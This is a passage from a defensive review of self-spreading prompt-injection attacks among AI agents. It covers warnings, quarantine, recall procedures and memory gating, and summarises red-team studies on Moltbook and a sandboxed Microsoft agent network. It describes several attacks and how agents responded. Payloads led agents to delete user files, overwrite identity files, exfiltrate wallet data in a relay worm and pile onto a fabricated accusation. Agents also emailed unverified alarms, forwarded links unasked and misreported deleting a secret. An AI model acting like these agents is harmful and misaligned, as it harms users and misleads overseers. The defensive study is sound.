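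Both kinds of defence reduced the spread of the malicious instructions and made agents less likely to carry them out. They also tended to make the agents worse at collaborating, which is the "tax" in the title. The agents had few tools and the models are now old, so the loss may be larger or smaller today. The difficulty probably remains, because teamwork requires agents to act on unexpected requests from one another.

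When attacks are rare, a warning can do more harm than good even if it makes agents refuse only a few more legitimate messages. Suppose one message in 1,000 carries a payload and a warning makes agents refuse 2% of legitimate messages. They would refuse about 20 legitimate messages for every payload they received. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the payload could do and whether a refused sender can ask again.

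The vaccines suggest a different way to prepare agents for a notice. An operator could give each agent an invented memory of receiving a notice and handling it correctly, by leaving the listed entries unopened and carrying on with other work. The memory would need no hostile text because it would only teach the agent how to handle a notice. This is an extrapolation, and the memory might also make agents too ready to obey anything that resembles a notice.

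A milder measure is to tell agents only where each message came from. In Lee and Tiwari's version, LLM Tagging, the runtime labels each agent's output so that the next model can tell it apart from the user's words. They propose it as an addition to other safeguards, and the label blocked all their attacks when combined with a special symbol in the text.

The virus-chain results suggest that labeling messages with the sender's name does little on its own. The runtime there labeled every message this way, and the action payloads still infected about half of the agents they reached. The name doesn't show whether the sender is infected. But the label would be a convenient place for a warning. Once the runtime suspected B, it could add a fixed code beside B's name on each message it delivered, and D would see the warning when it read B's message.

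### Correction after an agent has acted

A warning often arrives after the recipient has accepted a payload and built something on it. The cures are evidence that an agent can still change course at that stage. Another conversation from Papadopoulos and colleagues is less encouraging, though it concerns a belief rather than an order to do something harmful.

In one exchange, an infected agent argued that agents deserve moral consideration. It sent its partner a record of about 200 lines from an earlier discussion and advised the partner to be suspicious of it. The partner read the record and adopted the belief. It also criticised how the sender had framed the exchange. The sender conceded the point and told the partner not to copy the method.

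By then, the partner had saved the record and its own reflections in two files. It went on to write a third, questioning the belief again from the beginning. The researchers think these extra notes may have made the payload more persistent. The case shows how trying to examine an idea critically can leave more copies of it for the next session to read. It doesn't test a full retraction, because the sender had withdrawn only its method.

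Even a successful correction can leave the payload in files. In one of the AI-supremacy runs, agents wrote a program that inserted the payload's text at the top of other files in the project. They also changed a startup file to display part of the text whenever someone opened a command line. Convincing all the agents that the ideology was false would have left these changes in place. An agent that joined the next day would have found the text throughout the project, with no sign that anyone had rejected it.

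Some actions can't be corrected. The agent that deleted a user's files first listed them and asked its partner for the full instructions, then started deleting two turns later. A notice during those two turns could have saved the files. One that arrived afterwards could only have stopped the agent from later deleting credentials and copying the payload into its identity file.

Correcting agents one at a time also leaves them open to reinfection. At the same 55% success rate, a reset agent that meets two infected ones has about an 80% chance of catching the payload again. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that an operator would have to reset most infected agents at once unless there were a vaccine. Their advance warning could serve as one. An operator who restores an agent's files after an infection should add the warning before reconnecting the agent to the others.

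### Are simple warnings enough?

Papadopoulos and colleagues consider mind viruses a limited threat at present, partly because a short warning defeats them. They argue that a payload can survive many hops only if it clearly tells each agent to pass it on, since payloads with weaker instructions died out. The warning tells agents to refuse that kind of request. An attacker could hide the request to avoid triggering the warning, but the payload would then be less likely to spread.

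They add that defenders have the easier job, because finding a payload takes many generations of testing and may fail, whereas an operator can edit a paragraph in minutes. They also think some models no longer need the warning. A search for payloads that would spread among copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed even when the agents had an almost empty identity file, and the model behaved as though the warning were always there.

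The claim that successful payloads must be explicit is the weak point, because the search was unlikely to find any other kind. *Thought Virus* shows that a bias can spread between agents without instructions. In networks of six agents, connected in two different ways, a single agent prompted with apparently unrelated tokens spread the bias to all the others. The bias weakened as it spread but persisted, and the warning's test would not catch it.

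That bias is much milder than an order to delete files, and a payload that weakens at every step may never do much damage in a large network. But the bias means that the warning may not cover every way one agent can influence the next.

The warning also works only if the model gives it priority over whatever it reads later. Papadopoulos and colleagues accept that a jailbreak, text designed to make a model disregard its safety rules, might get an agent to ignore the warning. Results for Gemini 3.1 Pro suggest that such resistance can be fragile. The model withstood nearly all the payloads with the default identity file, but did so less reliably when the researchers replaced that file with a single line stating that its identity was not yet defined.

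The runtime should keep the warning in a part of the standing instructions that neither the agent nor its tools can change. In the experiments, the warning was in the identity file, which the agent could edit. The modified installation script from the imitation social network overwrote that whole file, so an agent that ran it would have lost the warning and picked up the payload at the same time.

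Based on these experiments, an operator should give every agent the advance warning, because no other measure tested achieved as much for so little effort. The warning would also prepare agents to take a later notice seriously, if that notice comes from the runtime and doesn't ask them to spread it. But the evidence is limited to four payloads and a search against one small model. An attacker can obtain the same model and keep testing wordings against the same warning, and needs only one that works. If agents can delete files or send outside mail, the operator still needs controls that work even when an agent misjudges a message.

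## Quarantine and recall in shared memory and message queues

Quarantine works even when an agent would misjudge a message, because the agent never sees it. If the runtime withholds entry 25 from agent D, D doesn't have to decide whether to obey it. A compromise notice should therefore reach the runtime before it reaches any agent, and trigger a fixed procedure. That procedure also has to include recall, which withdraws the outputs B has already sent and anything other agents derived from them. Recall is harder than quarantine because C has already read some of B's messages and built on them.

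### Running a recall

Suppose the runtime has a bounded notice that names B and covers entries 18 to 25. C has read messages 18 and 19, and has used 18 to write note 24 and message 25. The runtime can then take six steps:

1. It stops delivering B's messages and suspends B's tools.
2. It moves the unread entries, 20 to 23 and 25, into quarantine without showing them to any model.
3. It hides 18 and 19 from the message history, so that no agent reads them again after a restart.
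4. It traces what came from them. The log shows that C read 18 before writing 24 and 25, so the runtime hides note 24, suspends C and looks for anything else C has written since.
5. It resets B to a checkpoint (a saved copy of its context and files) from before it opened the page, and C to one from before it read 18.
6. It replays the clean work. C gets any messages from A that arrived after its checkpoint, and B repeats its research with the hostile page blocked.

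B's new report becomes entry 26. C uses it to write a new note (27) and a new message to D (28). D reads 28 and never sees 25.

A and D have read nothing from B or C since entry 18, so neither needs a reset unless it found note 24 in shared memory. To find out, the runtime has to check its record of what it put into each agent's context. If A has read note 24, A is contaminated too, and the runtime must trace A's outputs and reset it.

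The latest checkpoint may already contain the injection. *SafeHarness* (2026) describes a security layer that returns a session to its last checkpoint once it has confirmed an injection. In one test, an attacker inserted four invented conversation turns that gave the agent permission to delete files. The software intercepted four tool calls, identified the permission as fabricated and rolled the session back. But if a runtime saved C after entry 17 and again after entry 19, restoring the later copy would put the payload back into C's context. The runtime should use the log to choose a checkpoint saved before the payload entered C's context.

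Replaying the work may lead C to write a slightly different plan, so an operator who needs the original wording can't count on getting it back. In *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems*, Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra (2026) ran the same clean workflows five times each on 20 tasks, with the models' randomness set to the minimum. Most pairs of runs followed the same steps, and the average difference was about 5%.

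The trace also has to cover changes outside messages and notes, such as edits to task lists. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) describes two robots, Alice and Bob, whose models received separate prompts. The researchers injected text only into what Alice observed. A shared planner read Alice's observations and, in 3 of 5 runs, wrote hostile subtasks into Bob's list. Alice's model also wrote tainted observations into the robots' shared memory. In the four-agent example, C is the planner, so if it had changed the team's task list after reading 18, the runtime would have to restore the list as well.

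### Time Warp and the antimessage

Computer scientists developed a similar kind of recall in the 1980s for simulations that run on many processors. In *Fast Concurrent Simulation Using the Time Warp Mechanism, Part I*, Jefferson and Sowizral (1982) let each process simulate events at its own pace. If a process has simulated events up to 10:05 and a message arrives about something at 10:02, the process returns to a state it saved before 10:02 and continues from there. Jefferson (1985) writes that the local clocks sometimes jump backward even though the simulation as a whole moves forward.

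By then the process may have sent messages based on work it is now abandoning. Colyer, in *Virtual Time*, a summary of Jefferson's paper, explains that the process must "unsend" all of them and reverse their side effects. To do so, it keeps a negative copy of every message it sends, called an *antimessage*. When it rolls back, it sends the antimessage after the original, and the two cancel out. Lecture slides by Fujimoto set out what the recipient does, which depends on how far the original has got:

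| State of the original message | What the recipient does | Equivalent in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting, not yet processed | Deletes the message and the antimessage | 20, 21 and 25 |
| Already processed | Restores an earlier state, sends antimessages for its own later messages, then deletes the pair | 18 and 19 |
| Not yet arrived | Keeps the antimessage until the original arrives, then deletes both | A delayed copy of 20 |

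A rollback in one process can cause rollbacks in others, and repeating the procedure eventually removes every effect of the error. The runtime uses the same procedure when it traces B's message 18 through C to message 25.

Agents can't use the antimessage in its original form, though, because it is a copy of the message it cancels, marked with the opposite sign. A recall of entry 18 would therefore repeat the payload. This is harmless in Time Warp because ordinary software matches the two messages and deletes them. For agents, the runtime should send only the entry number.

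Replay also takes more computation for agents. West (1988) found a shortcut for Time Warp called lazy re-evaluation, in which a process that returns to the same path after a rollback can reuse its saved states instead of recomputing them. In some tests this improved performance by as much as 38% over a rival method. An agent runtime could likewise reuse a saved output whose inputs haven't changed. But once C has read 18, the payload stays in its context, so removing it changes the input to every later step and C must redo them all.

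### If D has already sent the mail

Suppose instead that D opened entry 25 and emailed a customer before the notice arrived. D is now contaminated, so the runtime resets it along with B and C and traces whatever else D wrote, but the email remains in the customer's inbox.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent, shared environments in which several organisations agree on rules, and open networks with no central authority. An organisation can quarantine or recall content on its own only in the first. It can delete an entry from its own queue, but it has to ask a customer to delete an email. If the customer uses an agent to read mail, the request is also a compromise notice to that agent, so it shouldn't quote the payload.

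Time Warp avoids this problem by delaying anything irreversible. According to Fujimoto's slides, the system calculates the earliest simulated time that any future rollback could return to. Once an output is older than that, no rollback can undo the work behind it, so the system can safely release it.

An operator can copy the delay but not the guarantee, because no calculation gives the latest moment at which someone might discover an injection. That could be weeks after B read the page. If the runtime keeps D's emails in an outbox for ten minutes, it can recall any whose source comes under suspicion within that time. Delaying every email would make every customer wait ten minutes longer for a reply, so it makes sense to delay only those that depend on untrusted material.

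### How a recall can fail

A queue normally delivers messages in the order they arrived. If the runtime adds the notice to the end of C's inbox, C reads 20 and 21 first, and either may contain the payload. Notices therefore need a separate route. The runtime can keep a list of held entries and check it before every delivery, and again before every high-risk action, in case D was already reading entry 25 when the notice arrived. The checks take very little time compared with running a model. The bigger drawback is that the whole team depends on the list. If it becomes unavailable, the runtime must either stop all deliveries or risk delivering a payload.

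Automatic redelivery can undo a quarantine. Many message brokers, the programs that run queues, wait for the consumer to acknowledge each message. If no acknowledgement arrives in time, the broker treats the consumer as crashed and delivers the message again, perhaps to a different consumer. A runtime therefore can't hold entry 20 just by leaving it unacknowledged, because the broker will soon offer it to another consumer. Likewise, if an agent refuses to process a suspicious message and the software counts the refusal as a failure, the broker may pass the message to a less wary agent.

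Brokers offer a partial remedy called the *dead-letter queue*, which holds messages that consumers have repeatedly failed to process. It stops a faulty message from blocking others and lets an operator inspect it later. But the broker usually moves a message there only after a set number of attempts. That is fine for a message that crashes a program, but an agent reads the payload at every attempt, which gives an injection another chance to work. If a payload has a 20% chance of working at each attempt and the limit is five deliveries, it has a 67% chance of working before the broker sets it aside.

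The runtime should instead move the message to quarantine at the first suspicion, then acknowledge the original so that the broker stops sending it. It should also block both the entry number and the hash of the text for as long as any copy might return, because a delayed copy may arrive under a new number. Operators also need to disable any job that automatically returns dead-letter messages to the main queue, as is commonly done after fixing a bug. If the notice was a false alarm, someone has to release the messages deliberately, and C will receive them late and out of order.

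Summarising shared memory can undo a quarantine. Suppose an agent saves the notice beside notes 22 and 23, and a model later summarises all three. The notice contains no payload, but the summariser also reads the notes. It might drop the warning and keep the injected instruction, or combine them into a new note with no taint label. The runtime should keep the warning as a label on each held note and leave those notes out of any summary. If a summary already includes them, the runtime has to delete it and rebuild it from the clean originals. The operator must therefore keep the originals, which takes storage, and the agents are left with no memory of the incident.

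Someone also has to decide whether the held entries are harmful. If the runtime gives them to an ordinary agent with memory and messaging, the payload can spread through that agent. It is safer to use a temporary model with no tools, which reads one entry, returns a code from a fixed list and then loses its context. The payload can still cause this model to return the code for "clean", so that code alone shouldn't be enough to release an entry to an agent that can send mail. A human reviewer is more reliable and gives more detail, but takes longer.

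Reinfection is already likely when a reset agent meets two infected ones, and if the operator resets a larger group one at a time, at least one reinfection is almost certain. Suppose five agents are infected, and each contacts every agent that the operator has already reset, with a 55% chance of reinfecting it. The first agent reset is exposed to four infected agents, the next to three, and so on, for a total of ten contacts. The chance that none of them causes a reinfection is 0.45¹⁰, or about one in 3,000. The operator therefore has to suspend all the contaminated agents, reset them and clear their carriers before reconnecting any. In the example this stops only B and C, but in a closely connected team it could stop every agent.

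### Keeping unchecked notes out of trusted memory

A recall is easier if new notes don't go straight into the memory that agents rely on. *SMSR* (2026) points out that an agent writes to its memory during normal use, often after every interaction, so an attacker can add entries the same way. If several users share the store, one user's entries can affect the answers others get. An earlier attack, MINJA, exploited this and planted its entries about 98% of the time.

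Zha and Wang propose two stores. Summaries, tool outputs and the agents' own notes go into a *candidate store*, which the runtime never loads automatically. A *trusted store* holds the entries that it does load. The runtime promotes an entry from the first to the second only if it meets all five conditions:

| Condition | What the runtime checks |
| --- | --- |
| Schema | The entry has an approved format |
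| Source | The entry comes from a permitted source |
| Scope | The entry applies only where it is allowed to |
| Authority | The entry's authority is no higher than a set maximum |
| Lifetime | The entry expires within a set time |

A model may propose an entry but can't approve it. Suppose C proposes an entry saying that a customer prefers deliveries on Tuesdays. The format might have fields for a customer number, a day of the week and an expiry date, but none that could hold an order to forward a message. Zha and Wang's rules also exclude commands, changes to permissions, and instructions for future behaviour. When the runtime loads the entry, it shows the agent only the fixed fields and leaves out the original text.

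Under this scheme, notes 22 to 24 would still be in the candidate store when the notice arrived. No agent would have loaded them at startup, so the runtime could hold them there. For notes that matter only during one task, Zha and Wang use a write permission that expires when the task ends.

The gate can still let through a false fact, because an entry that an attacker has changed from Tuesday to Friday still has the right format, source and lifetime. The scheme also loses useful memories that don't fit a form, such as why a customer was unhappy. Adding a free-text field for them would let an attacker store the payload there. Zha and Wang accept this loss for the sake of safety.

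In their test of the whole defence, this gate rejected the payloads placed in candidate notes, but they give no rates. They credit the rejections to both the format check and a search for patterns typical of injections. That search isn't one of the five conditions, so the test doesn't show that the conditions alone would have been enough.

### Tests of tracing and repair

Two recent systems automate parts of a recall, though neither sends compromise notices to agents. *INFA-Guard* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies teams in which some agents push a wrong answer or a harmful use of a tool. It separates these attackers from "infected" agents, which start with a correct answer and later switch to a wrong one. "Infected" here covers more than agents that adopt a self-replicating payload, so the results apply only indirectly to the example.

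The distinction between attackers and infected agents is still useful because they need different treatment. INFA-Guard converts each agent's replies and messages into numbers, which a neural network uses to estimate whether the agent is an attacker, infected or healthy. It also uses the connections between agents. An infected agent must have caught the error from a neighbour, so if the network labels an agent infected but all its neighbours healthy, the system rechecks either that agent or its neighbours. It then replaces attackers with copies of a healthy agent and has a language model rewrite the infected agents' replies.

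When Zhou and colleagues treated only the attackers and left infected agents in place, attack success after three rounds was 11% higher for poisoned memories and 30% higher for tool attacks than when they treated both. This supports tracing B's influence to C rather than only shutting B down. In the full test on GPT-4o-mini, INFA-Guard cut the share of compromised agents from 67.5% to 2.1% for tool attacks and from 38.3% to 6.1% for poisoned memories. On a second model, Qwen3, a rival defence did better against tool attacks, at 0.3% compared with 3.7%, although Zhou and colleagues say INFA-Guard had the lowest attack rate in every setting.

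Rewriting an infected agent's reply also leaves the agent's context unchanged. Zhou and colleagues expect the agent to recover as it receives more correct answers. That may work for a mistaken fact, but a payload that instructs the agent to keep copying it would still be in its context in the next round. INFA-Guard has to observe at least one round of messages before it can act, which gives a fast payload time to spread.

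*PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the full procedure. The system builds a graph in which each node is one agent in one round, linked to the messages it received and to its own earlier state. A quick scoring program picks the three riskiest nodes. A small language model, the inspector, starts from each of these and explores neighbouring nodes to trace the path of the infection. A second model then decides which nodes are harmful and whether the problem came from a message, a tool, a memory or the agent itself.

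PropGuard treats harmful points with no harmful predecessor as the sources. It repairs those, for example by cleaning a memory or running a tool again, then replays everything downstream in order. Yan and colleagues compared this with simply cutting off the suspect points, in teams with random connections. Each cell gives the share of agents compromised, followed by the share of tasks on which the team as a whole got the right result or resisted the attack:

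| Attack | No defence | Cut off suspects | Repair and replay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misleading prompts | 45.3% / 55.0% | 22.7% / 76.7% | 18.3% / 83.3% |
| Tool attacks | 48.3% / 51.7% | 10.3% / 86.7% | 7.3% / 96.7% |
| Poisoned memories | 45.7% / 53.3% | 11.3% / 85.0% | 7.7% / 93.3% |

Repair and replay did better on both measures. Cutting agents off also removes the correct information they would have passed on. This result is the best evidence for replaying C's clean work instead of leaving C disconnected.

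In one case where some agents had poisoned memories, all three starting points PropGuard chose were honest agents that the attackers had influenced. The inspector worked back from them and found every attacker, but it also included one honest agent by mistake. Because of this false alarm, PropGuard had that agent write its answer again, and the team still reached the right result.

The two sets of tests don't agree on how well INFA-Guard works. Yan and colleagues followed the earlier study's protocol and used the same model, but they found that tool attacks compromised 17.7% of agents with INFA-Guard, compared with 2.1% in the earlier study. Part of the difference may come from timing, because Yan and colleagues applied the defences after three rounds of discussion. Figures like these are useful for ranking defences within one study, but they are a poor guide to how often a defence would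 fail elsewhere.

PropGuard's list of harmful points is the closest thing in these tests to a compromise notice. It identifies the affected agents, the rounds and the type of source, but it goes to the repair software, not to other agents. The models that compile the list read the suspect text, so a payload could target them, but their decisions are simple enough to express as codes. The inspector chooses the next point or stops. The second model gives a yes or no, one of four sources and one of four kinds of harm, which together take five bits. The repair step is riskier because a model may write new text after reading the old text.

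### Containing an agent that makes the wrong decision

A recall starts only after someone suspects B, so D needs protection before then. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested one kind of protection in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*. Their pipeline had a Supervisor that passed tasks along in a fixed order, a Researcher that found information, a Validator that approved or rejected actions, and an Executor that carried them out on a database of email records. They used 36 safe and 24 unsafe tasks, and ran most set-ups three times with one model.

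Before the Executor acted, ordinary software verified a signed, single-use token for the task, then checked a separate policy on which actions were allowed. In one attack, the researchers replaced the Validator with a routine that approved everything. With the Validator compromised, the Executor carried out every unsafe action without the checks and none with them.

The researchers also tested each check alone, in a single run. When the attacker had the signing key, the policy stopped all the attacks but the token stopped none. The original policy came from the same labels the researchers used to score the results, so its perfect score shows only that the software enforced it. They then repeated the attacks with both checks on, using a short list of permitted actions written without those labels. The Executor again carried out no unsafe actions.

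D could use a similar policy that, for instance, lets it email only certain recipients. This would work without a notice, even if D believed the payload. But the policy checks only the type of action and what it affects, so if D may email existing customers, the policy would let it send one of them the payload.

In the other attack, a document the Researcher retrieved contained a fake approval. The Validator detected something wrong and approved none of the unsafe tasks, but it also rejected the safe task in 53 of 108 safe trials (49%). Safin and colleagues then added an Observer, another call to the same model, which removed claims of prior approval before the Validator saw them. False rejections fell to 8 (7%).

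The Observer deletes the suspect claim and passes on the rest. Safin and colleagues don't describe any message telling the Validator about the deletion. With the claim removed, the Validator approved 3 of the 72 unsafe trials, up from none, probably because seeing the fake approval had made it more cautious. The policy check blocked all three. A notice with a fixed code might preserve the warning without showing the claim, but nobody has tested whether it would also bring back the false rejections.

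These figures are rough. The false rejection rate without the Observer varied widely between runs, with a 95% interval of 28% to 70%. The fake approval was also obvious, and in a separate test the Observer distinguished clean documents from hijacked ones without error. A payload that resembles ordinary project notes would be harder to spot.

### Holding too much or too little

Treating every contaminated agent as suspect means holding a lot of harmless work. Suppose each contaminated agent writes to three new agents per round. After three rounds, one hostile page has contaminated 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 agents. If each infected agent infects 55% of those it writes to, only about 10 of the 40 are infected, so a full recall would reset about 30 agents that never adopted the payload.

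Missing a few infected agents can restart the outbreak. If the operator tries to reset only the infected agents and finds 8 of the 10, the remaining two write to six more agents and infect about three of them in the next round. The operator then has to repeat the recall.

Searching only the agents that behaved strangely can miss bad outputs. Mazhar and colleagues corrupted tables, documents, images and audio files, and compared 614 runs with clean versions of the same tasks. In 40.3% of the runs, the agents took a noticeably different route but still reached the right answer. In 15.3%, they followed almost the same steps as before and got it wrong. A runtime that quarantined outputs because of unusual behaviour would hold many of those right answers and miss the wrong ones. These were data errors, not injections, but a payload that left an agent's normal routine intact would be equally hard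 to see. Mazhar and colleagues also recorded which earlier items each output depended on, and a runtime could use that kind of record to find suspect outputs however normal they look.

Zha and Wang treat the choice as a problem of cost. Blocking any one step of their write, read and action sequence stops an infection, but each block also interrupts some useful work. The ideal policy breaks every dangerous sequence at the lowest total cost:

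minimise the sum of *cost*(*c*) over all blocks *c*, with at least one block in every sequence

Finding the exact answer is impractical in a large system, and no one can list all the sequences in advance. Zha and Wang therefore base the block on the type of carrier. They seal identity files but only restrict reads of ordinary working files.

The same reasoning suggests applying the reversible steps of a recall widely and those that destroy work or evidence selectively. If the alarm was false, holding an unread message only delays it, so the runtime can hold everything derived from B at once. A reset discards work, so the runtime can postpone it for an agent that cannot send messages, write to shared memory or act outside the system. It should reset C before reconnecting it, because C can write to both D and the shared memory. Deleting the quarantined entries destroys evidence and makes any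 mistake permanent, so it can wait until an investigator has finished with them.

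## What has been seen in agent networks outside the laboratory

Researchers ran those recall tests on small teams of agents they had built themselves. In larger networks, agents belong to different people and run for weeks, and nobody scripts their conversations. None of the networks described below is known to have used bounded notices or recalls. The nearest evidence comes from agents that cautioned one another and from false alarms.

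### Attempts to spread on Moltbook

Moltbook is a discussion site for AI agents, modelled on Reddit. For *Form Without Function* (2026), Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts, 6.7 million comments and more than 120,000 agent profiles from the site between 27 January and 9 March 2026.

Papadopoulos and colleagues searched a similar collection, running to 18 March, for ideas that agents were passing on. They began with 1.4 million posts and discarded about half because they mentioned a token that spammers were promoting. A keyword search for signs of spreading, such as requests to repost or to change an identity file, left about 35,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified roughly 2,000 of these, from about 400 accounts, as real attempts to start something self-spreading.

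To see whether any attempt had spread, the researchers looked for other posts with the same links or unusual names, the same ten-word sequence, or a similar overall meaning. Several clusters looked like successful infections at first. In almost every one, a handful of accounts had written most of the posts, and activity died away soon after those accounts stopped posting.

The clearest example was a post that asked agents to write in a community called m/askmoltys and to repeat the invitation in their future posts. Seven accounts, posting at the same regular rate, produced most of the traffic. Some other agents complied, so the payload spread one hop, but there was no sign of a second.

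A crab-themed religion called Crustafarianism spread somewhat better. One account was responsible for most of the posts, but other agents kept writing about the religion for a while after that account slowed down. The campaign also offered an installation command that overwrote an agent's identity and memory files. Other agents made fewer than ten posts containing the command. The religion had also become popular with people, so human operators may have caused some of the spread.

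Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that there was probably no successful mind virus on Moltbook. But their search covered public posts, so it would have missed an agent that saved a payload and forwarded it by email. They also point out that an attacker on Moltbook has little need for self-replication, because any post can reach any agent and flooding the site with automated posts is easier.

### How agents there answered risky posts

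That search counted attempts to spread but did not count warnings. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, looked at replies instead, using 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments. They marked a post as "action-inducing" if it contained any of a list of cues such as "run", "must" or "how to", and 7,173 posts (18.4%) did. They then used keywords to sort the replies into endorsements, cautions, hostile remarks and everything else.

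Action-inducing posts drew a larger share of cautions and a slightly smaller share of endorsements than other posts. Most replies were neutral, and across the whole collection endorsements outnumbered cautions. So agents on the site sometimes warned about instructions without an experiment set up to make them do it.

The keywords are crude, so a post saying "you should read this poem" would count as action-inducing, and a reply calling an investment "risky" would count as a caution. Manik and Wang also had no record of whether any agent carried out an instruction or held back because of a warning.

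Their collection probably also misses many replies. It contains 5,712 comments, so at least 85% of the posts have no recorded comment. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, counted 345,580 comments on 137,485 posts over nine days, about 2.5 per post. Including the missing replies could change the balance between caution and endorsement.

Zhang and colleagues also found that hostile posts drew six times as much engagement as ordinary ones. Some of that engagement may have been warnings. On a site that promotes busy threads, a public warning could bring more readers to the post it warns about, which is a reason to deliver a compromise notice separately from the thread.

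The warnings probably didn't change much. According to Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams*, upvotes, downvotes and comments on Moltbook have no effect on how the bots behave. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents ignored soft guidance, such as advice to stay on topic, until it became an explicit step in the checklist they execute. A warning in a comment thread is also soft guidance. If notices work the same way, the runtime would have to build the precaution into the agent's routine or enforce it directly.

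### A worm and a false accusation at Microsoft

Warnings seem to have had more influence on agents in a platform inside Microsoft, where the agents had persistent context. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on a live but sandboxed network of more than 100 agents, each acting for a person. The agents ran on several OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5 variants, and woke every few minutes. They could post in a forum, send private messages, trade goods and vote on one another's posts.

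In the worm test, the attacker sent one agent a message presented as a relay game. The agent was supposed to send back its owner's private wallet data, choose another agent from the directory and pass the instructions on. All six agents in the test group complied. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, using over 100 model calls at the owners' expense. It stopped only when the agents reached their action limits.

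Microsoft Research records no warning from any of the six. A public warning might have come too late anyway. The worm circulated for twelve minutes, and the platform made agents wait 30 minutes between forum posts, so an agent that had just posted could not have warned the forum in time. Rate limits are useful against worms, but compromise notices need an exemption, and the exemption is safe only if the runtime writes the notices.

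In another test, the attacker manipulated one agent, called Bob in the write-up, into posting a false warning that a second agent, Charlie, was behaving suspiciously. The attacker then nudged a few others to vote and comment. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and Bob wrote 108 of them. Some agents invented supporting evidence, including a claim that Charlie had been probing for access permissions. One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes.

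Low scores on this platform restrict an agent's access to some tools, so a campaign like this could take tools away from an uncompromised agent or silence one that objects. The campaign is also a good argument against letting recipients vote on whether a notice is true, because the 42 agents' comments all came from one planted claim and so were not independent.

In a third test, the attacker faked corroboration. Three accounts with official-sounding names contacted agents about an invented audit, and each named the other two as people who could confirm it. Some agents refused, including one that remarked that "a chorus is not a credential", but many complied. One of those received all three messages within eight seconds and replied with the names of five agents it had been talking to, along with summaries of their conversations. Another ran a function that added the attacker's text to its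 own standing instructions.

A few agents on the platform began warning others without anyone telling them to. One regularly posted that it was seeing more suspicious content, though its instructions said only to protect its owner's private data. Another wrote a privacy manifesto that became one of the top posts. Other agents later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before.

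This is the best sign from a live network that warnings between agents can help. But the write-up gives no refusal rates before and after the manifesto, and agents may have become warier for other reasons, such as having seen the earlier attacks. The warnings were also too general for a runtime to use in quarantining anything, because "suspicious content" doesn't identify an agent or a message.

Microsoft Research proposes limiting how many hops a message can travel, quarantining suspected outbreaks, checking that apparent witnesses are independent, and logging where information came from. It doesn't propose compromise notices as such, but the logs would supply the information a notice needs.

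Hop limits also depend on those logs. In another test, an agent asked to collect information about a colleague wrote its own, friendlier request instead of forwarding the attacker's. After the first hop, nothing in the text pointed to the attacker. A counter attached to the original message would have restarted from zero unless the runtime recorded that the new message derived from the old one.

### A useful warning and several false alarms

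*Agents of Chaos* reports a clear case of one agent warning another. In the study, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a small group of OpenClaw agents that had email, persistent memory and shared chat channels.

A researcher separately asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When their owner later reminded them to deal with their email, both agents posted in a shared channel, summarizing what they had been doing. Doug read Mira's summary and told Mira that the researcher had made the same request to both of them. Doug described the pattern as a friendly research conversation, then a request to list files, then a request to move some. Mira asked the owner for guidance and promised to stop complying with that researcher's file requests.

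Doug described the requests without repeating them as orders, and Mira could check the warning against its own messages. But the warning was about a person rather than an infected agent, and it came after Mira had moved the file. It also depended on luck, because Doug learned of the problem only when the owner's reminder prompted both agents to post summaries.

The same willingness to share can spread a false alarm. After seeing this exchange, a researcher impersonated the owner of another agent, called Ash, told the agent that a made-up person was planning violence, and asked it to tell everyone it could. Without checking whether the claim was true, Ash emailed its whole contact list and tried to post on Moltbook, but a temporary suspension blocked the post. Within minutes, recipients were asking about the message.

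In one test, a researcher sent the agents Doug and Mira an email that closely resembled a compromise notice. He claimed to be their real owner, said an impostor had taken over his email and chat accounts, and asked them to stop listening to the impostor. The story was false, so both agents were right to refuse.

Two agents were told that their creator's chat account had been compromised, and they checked by asking that account. Whoever answered claimed to still be their creator, and the agents accepted this as proof. They then congratulated each other on spotting the trick, although both had relied on the same account. An impostor would have given the same answer, so they would have rejected a true warning just as confidently. To check such a claim, an agent needs a way to reach its operator outside the suspect channel.

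In another case, the carrier changed after the agent Ash had accepted it. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to save a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added a list of banned members with invented reasons. When asked to enforce the bans, Ash removed people from the server. It also sent the link to another agent, Jarvis, without being asked.

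The runtime would have needed to block the document's address for both agents. Blocking the altered document by its hash would have failed as soon as the researcher edited it again, and cleaning Ash's memory wouldn't have helped Jarvis, which had its own copy of the link.

An operator also can't rely on an agent's report that it has acted on a notice. Ash once reported that it had deleted a secret when the data was still recoverable. In another case, it announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, and then responded again. The runtime should check directly that an entry is in quarantine.

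### Software worms and agents' files

Injections can also reach agents through ordinary software. A package worm steals a developer's publishing credentials and uses them to release infected versions of the developer's packages. The real incidents Matsuoka lists include package worms, packages published by agents, and malicious changes that persisted in agents' stored state.

He found no public case up to 5 August 2026 that combined every part of his worst scenario, in which a hidden instruction lies dormant in many agents, a later message activates it, and the agents destroy both data and backups. This does not rule out prompt worms, which need not lie dormant or destroy anything.

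Infected packages are usually reported in a security advisory, which can identify the package and the affected versions without quoting the malicious code. This makes it quite similar to a bounded notice. The two differ if the package has changed an agent's configuration, because a developer who follows the advisory and removes the package still has the altered file, which the agent loads again at the next start. Matsuoka makes the same point about other carriers, noting that deleting a hostile email doesn't clean a memory it has already changed, and that replacing the model doesn't remove a malicious add-on.

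The advisory should therefore also name the files to restore. It shouldn't quote the lines the package added to them, because many developers will have a coding agent do the clean-up.

Agents can also create a shared channel that could spread an injection, even without a prompt worm. OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026 when they used an unsanctioned message board.

### Who wrote the warnings?

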